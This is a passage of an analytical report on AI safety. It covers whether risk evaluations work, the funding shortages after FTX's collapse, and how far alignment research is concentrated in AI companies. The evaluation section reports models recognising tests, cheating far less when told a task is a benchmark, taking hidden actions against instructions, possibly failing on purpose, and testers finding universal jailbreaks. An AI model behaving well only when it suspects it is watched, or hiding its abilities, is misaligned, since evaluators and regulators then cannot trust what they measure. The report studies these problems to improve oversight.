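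Demand from policymakers explains this work less well than it explains evaluations. No government has yet signed a treaty that requires inspectors in data centres, so the researchers are preparing for a policy that may never be adopted. The two kinds of work also require different skills. Someone who designs tests for deception could easily have become an alignment researcher, but a specialist in tamper-proof chips probably would not have.

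### Does testing make AI safer?

Gabriel Mukobi argued against relying on tests in *Reasons to Doubt the Impact of AI Risk Evaluations* (2024). Tests reduce risk only if people learn something new from them and somebody then acts on it, and either step can fail. Much of the harm from AI depends on how people use it, which a test of the model alone won't reveal. A company may also ignore a bad result or break its promise. Researchers who build tests are not spending that time making models safer, and a good measure of a dangerous ability could help someone who wants to develop it.

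Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 supports part of this criticism. Only American organisations vetted the model. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's Astra in the same period, but however good its tests were, it had no power to insist on testing Mythos 5.1.

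Evidence from tests has, however, changed what developers do. Opus 4 and Astra both came out with costly safeguards that their developers might otherwise have postponed. OpenAI's new monitoring needed about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. As the title suggests, OpenAI was also responding to a real security incident, so tests were only part of the reason for the change.

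Evidence about safeguards can lead governments to act too. Jones reported that the US banned exports of an earlier generation of Mythos in the summer of 2026, after the Department of Commerce raised concerns that users could get around its guardrails. The government later restored access. The ban needed a specific technical reason, and it was far stronger than anything in the voluntary commitments.

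Repeated attacks by testers have probably also improved safeguards. A British government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the institute's experts took minutes to find a universal (all-purpose) jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for the next, about 40 times as long. The institute had been working with the AI companies on their defences, though the companies had commercial reasons to improve them anyway. The institute's experts still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

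Another reply is that safety research needs measurements for its own purposes. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo reported that models took hidden actions against their instructions about thirty times less often after training meant to stop this. Without tests for scheming, the researchers could not have known whether the training worked. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which may explain some of the improvement.

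### What an evaluation cannot show

A model may fail a test of an ability it has because the testers wrote poor instructions, gave it the wrong tools or stopped too early. Even if they avoid these mistakes, a model that fails 100 independent attempts at a task could still have a true success rate as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, which matters most for attacks that need to work only once.

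Companies can also move the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new versions of two thresholds, one for the automation of AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in the same month that Astra approached the critical level. In 2025 it had reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Early thresholds were often vague or measured the wrong thing, so there are good reasons to revise them. But a company that revises a threshold just as its own model approaches it has an obvious conflict of interest, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a flaw or serving its own interests.

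The newest problem is that models recognise tests. In a pre-release test by the British institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This figure doesn't show that the model was sure it was being tested or that it behaved differently as a result. It also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from ordinary work, where it might have the same suspicion. Earlier evidence suggests that models can tell them apart to some extent. When Anthropic translated the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 into readable text, it found signs of test recognition in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts but in under 1% of real conversations.

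It is harder to establish whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic's automated audits flagged 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts as cases where the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did not report how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that information, readers cannot correct the other results for the effect of test recognition.

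peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, made a rough attempt to measure the effect in Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released alongside Mythos 5.2. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable cheated 34% of the time. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, it cheated 7% of the time. The same line hardly affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, so the exact numbers may not hold up. Fable had also cheated so little on most of a larger benchmark that peralice at first thought Anthropic might have solved the problem, but on tasks that looked less like traps it seemed to lie and exploit weak grading about as much as an earlier Claude model.

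This could mislead a regulator about how often a model cheats. Suppose a model cheats 34% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and 7% when it believes it is being tested. If it recognises 96% of tests, the testers will measure a rate of 0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34% ≈ 8%, less than a quarter of the rate in ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026) warned that the problem will become harder to detect as models improve, because they will probably get better at hiding that they know they are being tested.

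Testers can respond by making their tests more realistic. The four models that Souly and colleagues studied did little better than chance at telling tests in UK AISI's simulated AI company from real use. The 96% figure came from a newer model only eight months later, so realism may have to improve with every generation of models. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage of its own accord, but UK AISI wrote that it could not rule out that they behaved well because they had detected the test.

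When a model can tell that it is being tested, evaluations of its intent suffer more than evaluations of its ability. A model can hide what it knows about viruses by failing on purpose, but it can't fake knowledge it lacks, so a high score is still good evidence of danger, whereas good behaviour is much easier to fake. Evaluations are therefore more reliable for the thresholds that policymakers first asked for, on weapons and hacking, than they would be for any future rule that requires a developer to show that its model is aligned.

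## Which technical agendas and independent researchers went short of money?

Independent researchers and small groups had the most trouble finding money after 2022, and theoretical alignment work probably did too. The trouble began when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its charitable fund closed, which had nothing to do with governance. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

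### The FTX Future Fund

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, provided most of the money for the FTX Future Fund. At its launch in February 2022 the fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). The dataset of AI safety history lists $160 million as a launch pledge, but this seems to be the total awarded across all the causes the fund supported.

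AI safety received about a fifth of that. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the fund gave AI safety projects about $32 million between February and August 2022. The estimate leaves out later grants because recipients had to return many of them in the bankruptcy. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* (2022) cites a New York Times report that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations. But $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic, and the remaining $30 million is close to McAleese's estimate.

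At $32 million every six months, the funder would have given $64 million over a full year. By one count, Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, made $62 million of technical grants in 2022, so the field lost a funder that was giving at about the same pace.

The Future Fund was also unusually good at reaching individuals. It gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. By mid-June, regrantors had made 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants and investments. Regrantors could support people they knew personally, which helped researchers without an employer or publication record.

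The fund's staff resigned on the day of the bankruptcy and warned that the fund would probably not honour its commitments. Some university researchers never received the money it had promised them, and others tried to repay their grants before a court could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report. Some organisations kept their FTX money but were afraid to spend it.

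Open Philanthropy replaced part of the lost money. It gave $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees change careers, and made other rescue grants to organisations and academics. Ajeya Cotra, who had begun making its technical grants that same month, spent her first few months working full time on applicants who had lost FTX money, which left Open Philanthropy less time for other technical grants.

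### The Long-Term Future Fund runs short

Many people who had hoped for FTX money then applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, a small charity whose mostly part-time managers make grants to individuals and new projects. McAleese puts its median AI safety grant at about $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, and estimates that about two thirds of its money goes to AI safety.

Applications to the fund rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, as Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, reported. A later report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), *May 2023 to March 2024*, covers the following eleven months. The monthly rates and averages in this table follow from the totals in the two reports:

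| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Grants paid per month | 20 | 13 |
| Money paid per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Average grant | $37,200 | $38,000 |
| Applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Accepted, leaving out quick rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |

The fund responded to the shortage by making fewer grants rather than smaller ones, and an applicant's chance of success fell by about half. Spam, which fund managers thought had also lowered the acceptance rate, can't explain most of the fall. The rate fell just as steeply among applications that passed a first look, and quick rejections made up a smaller share of the total in the second period (19%) than in the first (25%).

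Acceptance rates are only useful for comparing a fund with itself over time. People in the field remember the Future Fund as generous, but it accepted 4% of the 1,700 applications to its 2022 open call. It had advertised widely, and many of the proposals were weak.

The Long-Term Future Fund first raised its standards at the end of 2022, because the whole field had less money. Under the new standards, it would have turned down 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. By July 2023 it had less than $1 million in reserve, about one month's spending. It had also put on hold roughly 40% of the grants that met the higher standards.

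EA Funds (2023), which runs the fund, appealed to the public for money that summer. Lawrence Chan, one of the fund's managers, had just reviewed a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, far more than the fund could afford. Oliver Habryka, another manager, said that many good applications came from people who had just finished the MATS fellowship, then called SERI MATS, and wanted to continue the research they had started there. These applicants could not easily wait, because they had no salary.

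Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. In August 2023 it replaced its fixed grants with an offer to add $2 to every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. calebp explained in *EA Funds organisational update* that both sides wanted the fund to be more independent, so that small projects would not all depend on one donor's opinion. The fund expected $120,000 a month from the public, which matching would raise to $360,000. It wanted to spend $1 million a month, so it expected to be $640,000 short.

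That change made the shortage worse, but it was not a decision to move money into policy. Open Philanthropy expected to spend any savings on other grants for reducing long-term risks, technical or not. It added that the offer was not necessarily a strong endorsement of the fund.

By mid-September the appeal had raised about $1.1 million in donations and firm promises, or $3.3 million with matching. Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager who posts as Linch, calculated that the fund could spend about $550,000 a month, 55% of its target. Donors had used up the matching offer by December, and by spring 2024 the fund had lowered its standards to roughly where they had been in early 2023.

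### Why individuals had more trouble than organisations

The shortage surprised people who had heard for years that money was plentiful. In July 2023, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that grantmakers had long had more money than good projects, but that this had reversed in the past month or two. Wentworth based this mostly on conversations with grantmakers. Several people in the field agreed, though some thought the change had come months earlier, when FTX collapsed.

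One of them suggested that FTX had worsened the shortage because its money encouraged people to start projects and move into the field, and when the money disappeared, those people needed support from the remaining funders. This fits the timing of applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, which nearly doubled in 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

Grantmakers were also short of time, which put individuals at a particular disadvantage. Checking a $25,000 grant to an unknown researcher can take as long as checking a much larger one to a well-known organisation. A grantmaker who completes 50 grants a year would give away $12.9 million if each grant were Open Philanthropy's median size, but only $1.25 million if each were the Long-Term Future Fund's. A funder with plenty of money but few staff will therefore tend to support organisations, even if it thinks just as highly of individuals.

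### How far did Open Philanthropy's technical grants fall?

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an analysis done in a few hours and posted in October 2024, sorts Open Philanthropy's published AI grants into policy and non-policy, then sorts the non-policy grants by subject. Evaluations and benchmarks made up 68% of the $28 million of non-policy grants in 2024 up to that point, mainly because of the benchmark programme. All other technical grants fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, and were projected to fall to $10.8 million in 2024, 83% below the 2022 level.

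Open Philanthropy's staff, by contrast, reported that its technical safety funding had grown. In *New roles on my team*, a recruitment post from October 2023, Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million of technical safety grants in 2022 and a similar amount so far in 2023, and said both figures were considerably higher than in the several years before. Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, put the total for 2024 at roughly $50 million, about half of it for benchmarks.

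| Estimate | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 analysis, without evaluations | $62.1m | $43.4m | $10.8m (projected) |
| Cotra, technical grants | about $25m | about $25m by October | no figure |
| Berger, technical research | no figure | no figure | about $50m |
| Berger, without benchmarks | no figure | no figure | about $25m |

The estimates for 2022 differ mostly because the October analysis counted everything except policy, including forecasting and programmes that bring people into the field, while Cotra counted only technical safety grants. Most of the $37 million difference probably consists of field-building and other grants that did not fund research directly.

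The October analysis gives the lower figure for 2024, most likely because it was based on a public list before the year was over. Its projection is consistent with assuming that November and December would match the average of the first ten months (32% of $28 million is about $9 million, and $9 million × 12 ÷ 10 = $10.8 million). A few large grants at the end of the year, or a delay in publishing earlier ones, would make that projection far too low. Berger also pointed out that the list generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's funds. Such donors supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, across all its causes.

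The classification is also uncertain, because the author usually sorted grants by name alone and expected some mistakes. A grant called "general support" could pay for interpretability, evaluations or both. The analysis also covered only grants that Open Philanthropy had filed under risks from advanced AI, while a separate team there paid for training and mentorship. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from 2026, gives a total of $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building in 2024, six times what the October analysis had found for the year so far.

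An 83% collapse in technical research funding is therefore very unlikely. By the staff's figures, technical grants other than benchmarks totaled about $25 million in both 2022 and 2024. Benchmarks and other evaluations made up between half and two thirds of the 2024 total, depending on the source, so nearly all the growth went to work that policymakers wanted.

Flat funding was still a problem because the field was growing. If the number of technical researchers rose by 21% a year, as McAleese's fitted curve implies, there were about 46% more of them in 2024 than in 2022 (1.21² ≈ 1.46). The same $25 million would have provided about 32% less for each researcher, before inflation. The large programmes for newcomers could make this worse, because each cohort needed research money once its training ended.

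### Was it a decision to prefer policy?

Open Philanthropy had few people who could assess technical research. In autumn 2023 its technical team had just grown from one person to two, compared with five on the governance team. Cotra thought that with more staff the technical programme could readily at least double its grants. Until then, Cotra was holding off on open calls because nobody would have had time to read the applications.

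The team had been larger in 2021, when three people worked on technical grants with part-time help from a fourth, but all three left that year for other jobs. One of them, Nick Beckstead, went on to run the FTX Future Fund. For a while nobody at Open Philanthropy was in overall charge of technical grants, and Cotra took over only in November 2022. The shortage of technical grantmakers therefore began well before any rush into policy.

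Open Philanthropy was not short of money overall either. According to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, a survey of funders from October 2023, it planned to increase its total giving that year from $650 million to $700 million. But after FTX failed, it raised its standard for grants on long-term risks because the total funding available for them had fallen. Some technical projects may have missed out on grants as a result, but the same standard would have applied to governance.

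Peter Favaloro, who took over technical grantmaking in late 2024, also blamed a lack of staff and difficulty hiring. But he added that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. This is hard to reconcile with the Long-Term Future Fund's long queue of good applications. The two funders may have been looking for different things. A $40,000 stipend for a promising beginner is a good use of a small fund's money, but it would make little difference to a funder that wanted to spend tens of millions.

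Berger wrote in March 2025 that the rate of technical spending had been "too slow". He gave two main reasons. The first was that Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire qualified senior people, and a search for an outside expert to lead the programme had failed. The second was that Open Philanthropy had been disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants, and had not adjusted quickly enough when better AI models made the research more productive.

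A funder that can't hire may value technical research highly and still underfund it. Disappointment with past results is a judgement about the research itself, and it probably made filling the vacancies less urgent. Neither reason means the funder had decided that policy was a better use of the money. In the same article, Berger called progress on policy in 2024 disappointing and technical research increasingly fruitful.

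These explanations come from the funder, which would find difficulty in hiring easier to admit than neglect. The governance team recruited in the same years and still reached five people. But technical grantmakers were probably harder to find, since anyone qualified to judge alignment research could also do it, often for a much higher salary at an AI company. Spending rose quickly once Favaloro had built a larger team, which also supports Berger's account.

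The evidence for a preference is stronger within technical research. Open Philanthropy had very little staff time for technical grants and devoted much of it to benchmarks, which governments and companies could use immediately. The October analysis warned that this would help people see dangerous AI arriving without making it any safer, and argued that few of the grants directly funded work to make systems aligned or controllable.

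### Theory and unaffiliated research

No funder has published how much money each research agenda lost. The October analysis had a category for theory, but the amounts are small and depend on how its author read the grant titles. The best evidence comes from individual cases and the subjects new funders chose.

Agent foundations lost its main institutional home in June 2024, when MIRI parted with Abram Demski and the rest of its agent foundations team. Outside funders had never been a full substitute for MIRI. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of how learning agents behave, received $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund to cover half of a two-year stipend, and MIRI paid the other half. A researcher funded this way can lose half their income if either funder runs short of money or changes its mind.

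Theory is also hard for funders to judge. Habryka, who assessed Kosoy's application, relied mainly on references and the quality of Kosoy's comments elsewhere, because he found nobody who could explain the research simply. An application to build a benchmark is much easier to assess because it can list the tasks, models and computing costs. This gives benchmarks an advantage when grantmakers have little time, even if they value theory as highly.

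The fund still approved some theoretical work, including $220,000 for Alexander Turner to spend a year on interpretability and shard theory, an attempt to explain how training gives an AI system its values. Habryka was not excited about most of Turner's chosen directions, but thought the grants to Turner were among the fund's best because the results had repeatedly been more interesting than expected. The fund had not yet paid the money when Bergal and colleagues published their report.

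New money from companies mostly went to agendas other than those that were short of it. In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million of grants for topics such as interpretability and scalable oversight. The AI Safety Fund, an industry-backed fund of more than $10 million set up in late 2023, chose its second group of projects from over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists several evaluations of hacking and other dangerous abilities, and one study of how AI agents might enforce rules on each other. Someone working on the theory of ideal agents had few places to apply, while a researcher with a new idea about interpretability had several.

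The Long-Term Future Fund became stricter about funding interpretability because the field had grown popular. Zhang and colleagues explained that other funders and employers now covered the area better, partly because of work by the fund's own grantees. One grantee, Logan Smith, had received $40,000 every six months for two years. Smith's team used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. Anthropic published similar research at about the same time, and Zhang believed the company later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported.

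People disagree about how much the small grants contributed. Zhang considered the work on sparse autoencoders, by independent researchers and Anthropic, some of the most meaningful progress in AI safety that year. A senior figure in the field objected that Anthropic's version was much more valuable, because only Anthropic had provided enough evidence to convince others to build on it. Even if this is right, $80,000 a year was a low price for testing an idea that a leading company also thought worth pursuing.

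The shortage also affected groups that helped independent researchers. The head of one such group, AI Safety Support, wrote in 2023 that experience with EA Funds was a significant part of the decision to close it. The head did not say whether the problem was money, delays or something else, so the comment is only weak evidence that the group closed for lack of funds.

Small groups working on unusual subjects were still appealing for modest sums two years later. In its *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025*, the Center on Long-Term Risk asked for $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget. It studies how to prevent outcomes that could cause enormous suffering, such as conflict between powerful AI systems. The appeal shows that it needed donors, but not that its funding had fallen.

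### The recovery

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy began to make up for its earlier shortfall in technical funding with an open call for technical research. It aimed to give at least $40 million within a few months, and possibly much more. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* lists 21 research areas in the call, which made it far broader than the earlier benchmark programme. The planned minimum was 1.6 times the roughly $25 million that went to technical research other than benchmarks in all of 2024.

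Spending then rose much faster. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, about twice the 2024 figure. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Other donors also arrived or expanded. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, compiled in mid-2026, gives these estimates for some of the largest. They include governance and count some money twice, because funders sometimes give through one another:

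| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20m |
| Manifund | $6m | $6m |

Theoretical alignment research has also gained funding, though through a large organisation. Coefficient Giving's basic funding for Resolution, whose founders include alignment theorists, is more than a thousand times Kosoy's two-year grant. With Christiano's return to ARC as well, the field has far more support than it had in 2024. Neither development replaces MIRI's agent foundations team, which studied different problems.

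Independent researchers have received much less of the new money. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts the Long-Term Future Fund at only about $3 million, a quarter of what it paid out in 2022, and warns applicants of possible delays while the fund is in transition. Manifund, an online platform where regrantors make quick public decisions, made 234 grants in 2025 totalling $6 million, an average of about $26,000. Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in 2026, takes general applications and plans four rounds a year. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has also begun making small grants to individuals and new projects.

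These four funders together expected to give about $33 million in 2026, less than 2% of the bulletin's total of roughly $1.8 billion. Independent researchers can also apply to larger funders or take jobs at organisations those funders support, so the share of money available to them is higher. Still, raising $10 million for a new institute with a famous founder is much easier than raising $40,000 for six months of unsupervised work.

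Across the field, experienced people now seem to be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion would come to about $1.7 million for each of the 604 technical staff in McAleese's 2025 count. Computing, security and training will use up a lot of it, but the existing researchers could not spend the rest well by themselves. Coefficient Giving has therefore started Project Tailwind to encourage ambitious new organisations, each of which will need a capable leader. Fellowships turn away many applicants, so the main shortage is of people experienced enough to run a project or supervise others.

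Some researchers doubt that a sudden abundance of money will help. In the 2023 discussion of Wentworth's post, two commenters imagined alignment research receiving $100 billion a year of public money, about a hundred times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. One argued that this would attract many projects that were about alignment only in name. Alignment research has no test as reliable as medicine's clinical trials, so poor work could go unnoticed and the people who did it could end up judging the next round of applications. The other replied that even very wasteful spending would produce more than a few hundred well-coordinated enthusiasts could.

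## Did alignment research become concentrated inside AI companies?

AI companies influence alignment research out of proportion to the share of its researchers they employ. While independent researchers competed for small grants, the companies hired staff, published many of the most cited safety papers and built models that few outsiders could examine.

Concentration can mean that AI companies employ most of the researchers, that they write the papers others build on, or that they control the models, computing power and data the research needs. Each of these can change without the others. Suppose a company employs a tenth of alignment researchers but owns the only copies of a model that other researchers want to study. A law giving outsiders access would end that control without changing where anyone worked.

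### How many researchers work for AI companies?

Estimates of AI companies' share of technical safety staff range from 14% to 42%. The low figure comes from McAleese's 2025 tables, which list 85 of 604 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The high figure replaces those 85 with the 373 people Olson counted in March 2026, a few of whom worked at xAI.

OpenAI accounts for nearly two thirds of the difference. According to Mentat, Olson counted about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI. McAleese's table lists 15 at OpenAI. Hiring can hardly explain a thirteenfold gap, so Olson probably included kinds of work that McAleese left out.

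| Source for company staff | Companies | Everyone else | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | 85 | 519 | 14% |
| Olson, with McAleese's figure for OpenAI | 188 | 519 | 27% |
| Olson | 373 | 519 | 42% |

McAleese's tables also leave out most university researchers. If 300 of them should be included, the companies' share of the total would be only 31%, even using Olson's count.

Safety teams could grow and still become a smaller share of company staff. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a secondhand source, reports that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees that March and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. To keep the same proportion, OpenAI would have to increase its safety staff from 200 to about 355. Hiring has shifted toward sales. Epoch AI found that, over about a year, sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of open positions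 at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

Training programmes publish little about how many of their graduates join AI companies. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads the MATS fellowship, said in a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*) that 80% of the fellowship's 446 alumni had gone on to permanent work in AI safety. That figure combines company staff, non-profit staff and independent researchers on grants.

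A 2025 alumni survey by MATS doesn't answer this question. Its results by cohort imply that about 81% of 106 respondents had some connection to a "frontier lab" and 95% to an AI safety organisation. MATS did not define these categories, and they overlap so much that the 81% can't simply be the share employed by AI companies. Successful alumni were also more likely to reply.

An analysis of 647 people from nine fellowships estimated that about 30, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. This suggests that few fellows had moved into making models more capable, but it doesn't show how many had joined the safety teams.

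### New employers outside the companies

Researchers also gained many new places to work outside the large companies. The dataset of AI safety history records 24 organisations founded in 2024, the most in any year, and 7 in 2025. Many were specialist groups of one to five people. For example, Transluce and Simplex study interpretability, and Palisade Research studies AI security. About a tenth of MATS alumni have co-founded safety start-ups, including Apollo Research and Timaeus.

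Counting organisations makes this growth look larger than it was. If each of the 24 had begun with five people, they would have employed 120 in total, fewer than Olson counted at OpenAI alone. The compiler also searched recent years more closely, which may have inflated the record.

Venture capital pays for some of this work, but about two thirds of the $268 million in the dataset went to three security firms: Protect AI, HiddenLayer and Lakera. Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $50 million. Like a large AI company, it may have to favour research that customers will buy.

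Non-profits and universities face fewer commercial pressures. The British institute's Alignment Project supports academics in several disciplines. Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people, which would make it larger than most groups founded in 2024.

Even so, some company teams have grown faster than the field. Kidd said Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, while FAR AI, a research non-profit, was doubling. McAleese estimated from a fitted curve that technical staff across the field was growing by 21% a year. Companies' share of researchers has therefore probably risen, though no earlier count measured it in the same way, and available estimates still put it below half.

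### Whose papers do other researchers build on?

The companies have a stronger position in influential research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. It compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington), all chosen for their significant contributions to research.

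The researchers divided credit for each paper among its authors so that no institution got full credit for work it shared with others. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper and half its citations.

| | Five companies | Six universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, before dividing credit | 383 | 795 |
| Safety papers, after dividing credit | 255 | 438 |
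| All generative AI papers, after dividing credit | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Citations to all those papers | 119,845 | 78,858 |
| Average citations per paper | 78 | 22 |

The companies wrote 37% of the safety papers (255 of 693) in this comparison with six universities. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety work than any of the universities. OpenAI's 64 papers on all generative AI subjects averaged 278 citations each.

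A few papers can dominate citation totals. The dataset seems to omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three quarters. Papers on methods that became standard in chatbots also get more citations.

Company safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing. Universities studied bias far more than companies did, and companies gave little priority to policy or to the effects of products in use. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of university papers. The low university figure suggests that commercial pressure is not the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues blame both business incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, but their counts can't show how much each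 contributed.

The study's definition of alignment is also broader than the AI safety field's, because it includes making models helpful and functional. A paper that mainly improves a product could therefore count as alignment research.

The 37% also does not measure the companies' share of the whole field, because the sample has no independent non-profits, government institutes or universities outside the United States. Its search terms, such as "language model" and "transformer", would miss much theoretical alignment work. Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website, which probably lowers the company total.

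The most cited safety research in this sample was concentrated in three companies, although universities produced most of the papers. The totals for the whole period do not show whether the companies' share of citations rose after 2022.

### Models, computing power and data

The companies have the most control over the most capable models. OpenAI let anyone download GPT-2 in 2019, but it did not do the same for GPT-3 or GPT-4. Outsiders can send such models questions and study the answers, but they need the developer's permission to examine a model's internals or see how its behaviour changed during training.

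Computing power is similarly concentrated in AI companies. Anthropic had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), about 800 times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to technical safety, security and field-building in 2026. Anthropic's commitments cover several years and are mostly for products and more capable models, so the ratio exaggerates the gap in safety research. But Anthropic can reassign a small part of its capacity to safety experiments that no non-profit could afford.

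Companies also have the best data on what their models do in ordinary use, because they can see conversations, failure reports and internal test results. Outside researchers mostly have public incident databases and small or outdated collections of chats. Anthropic has used a privacy-protecting tool to study how people use Claude and has published the results, but Strauss and colleagues point out that this research covered users of Anthropic's own app and left out businesses that build Claude into their products.

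Much useful research doesn't need the resources of an AI company. MATS gives each fellow a computing budget of $12,000, and Kidd said that most spend far less and hardly anyone runs short. But fellows may choose projects that fit the budget, so this doesn't show that $12,000 is enough for every important question. Researchers can also download open models, and in 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a set of interpretability tools for its open Gemma models.

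Governments could reduce the companies' advantage by requiring them to give outsiders access. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics limited samples of usage data, letting auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and allowing regulators to demand the rest. Companies would get some legal protection in return, as banks do when they report suspicious transactions. Without such rules, access depends on the companies' consent, as the British institute found when Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 for testing. Control over the leading models is therefore highly concentrated, and new non-profits cannot change that by hiring more people.

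### Why researchers join the companies

Pay is an obvious reason for alignment research to concentrate inside AI companies. Kidd estimated that a junior software engineer at a leading AI company earns about $350,000 a year, and guessed that many experienced staff on safety teams make over $1 million. Research scientists at FAR AI earned roughly $100,000 to $170,000, though Kidd thought this might have gone up. METR offered more than $300,000 for most jobs. Logan Smith's grants for independent research came to $80,000 a year.

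Kidd called this pay gap a "nonprofit tax" rather than a safety tax, because safety researchers at the companies earn the same as their colleagues. The companies set pay for both groups in a market where some top OpenAI researchers can make more than $10 million a year (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI also offered retention bonuses of over $2 million to staff who might leave for a start-up founded by its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Few nonprofits can match that pay for researchers who could do either safety work or other AI research.

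Some safety work is also done only inside the companies. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and distinguished research on new safety methods from the work of building those methods into products. Engineers doing the product work must make sure that a change that makes a model refuse more dangerous requests does not make it worse at coding or following ordinary instructions. They learn to manage these trade-offs on the developer's own systems, and the companies usually fill such jobs with engineers they already employ.

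Independent employers also had weaknesses. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where philosophers had studied AI risk since 2005, closed in April 2024, and small grants were scarce. According to the interviews, many organisations had money to hire but too few senior people to supervise beginners. A small non-profit that loses a senior researcher to a company may also lose its ability to train several junior ones. The companies were short of supervisors too. Kidd had heard of one manager in Anthropic's alignment science team with 18 direct reports.

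### Did the turn to policy cause this?

If the turn to policy caused the concentration, it should have taken people or money from independent technical research, and the companies' share of the research should have grown afterwards. MIRI's decision to part with its agent foundations team fits this explanation, but McAleese's tables list only 10 technical staff at MIRI before the change, far fewer than the 40 people a company team of 20 adds if it triples in a year.

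Money could have had a larger effect. The dataset records $18.4 million of governance grants in 2023, which would have covered the salaries of about 108 technical researchers at $170,000 each, before computing and overheads. This assumes that funders would otherwise have given the money to technical research, but Open Philanthropy, the largest of them, was already short of staff to assess technical grants.

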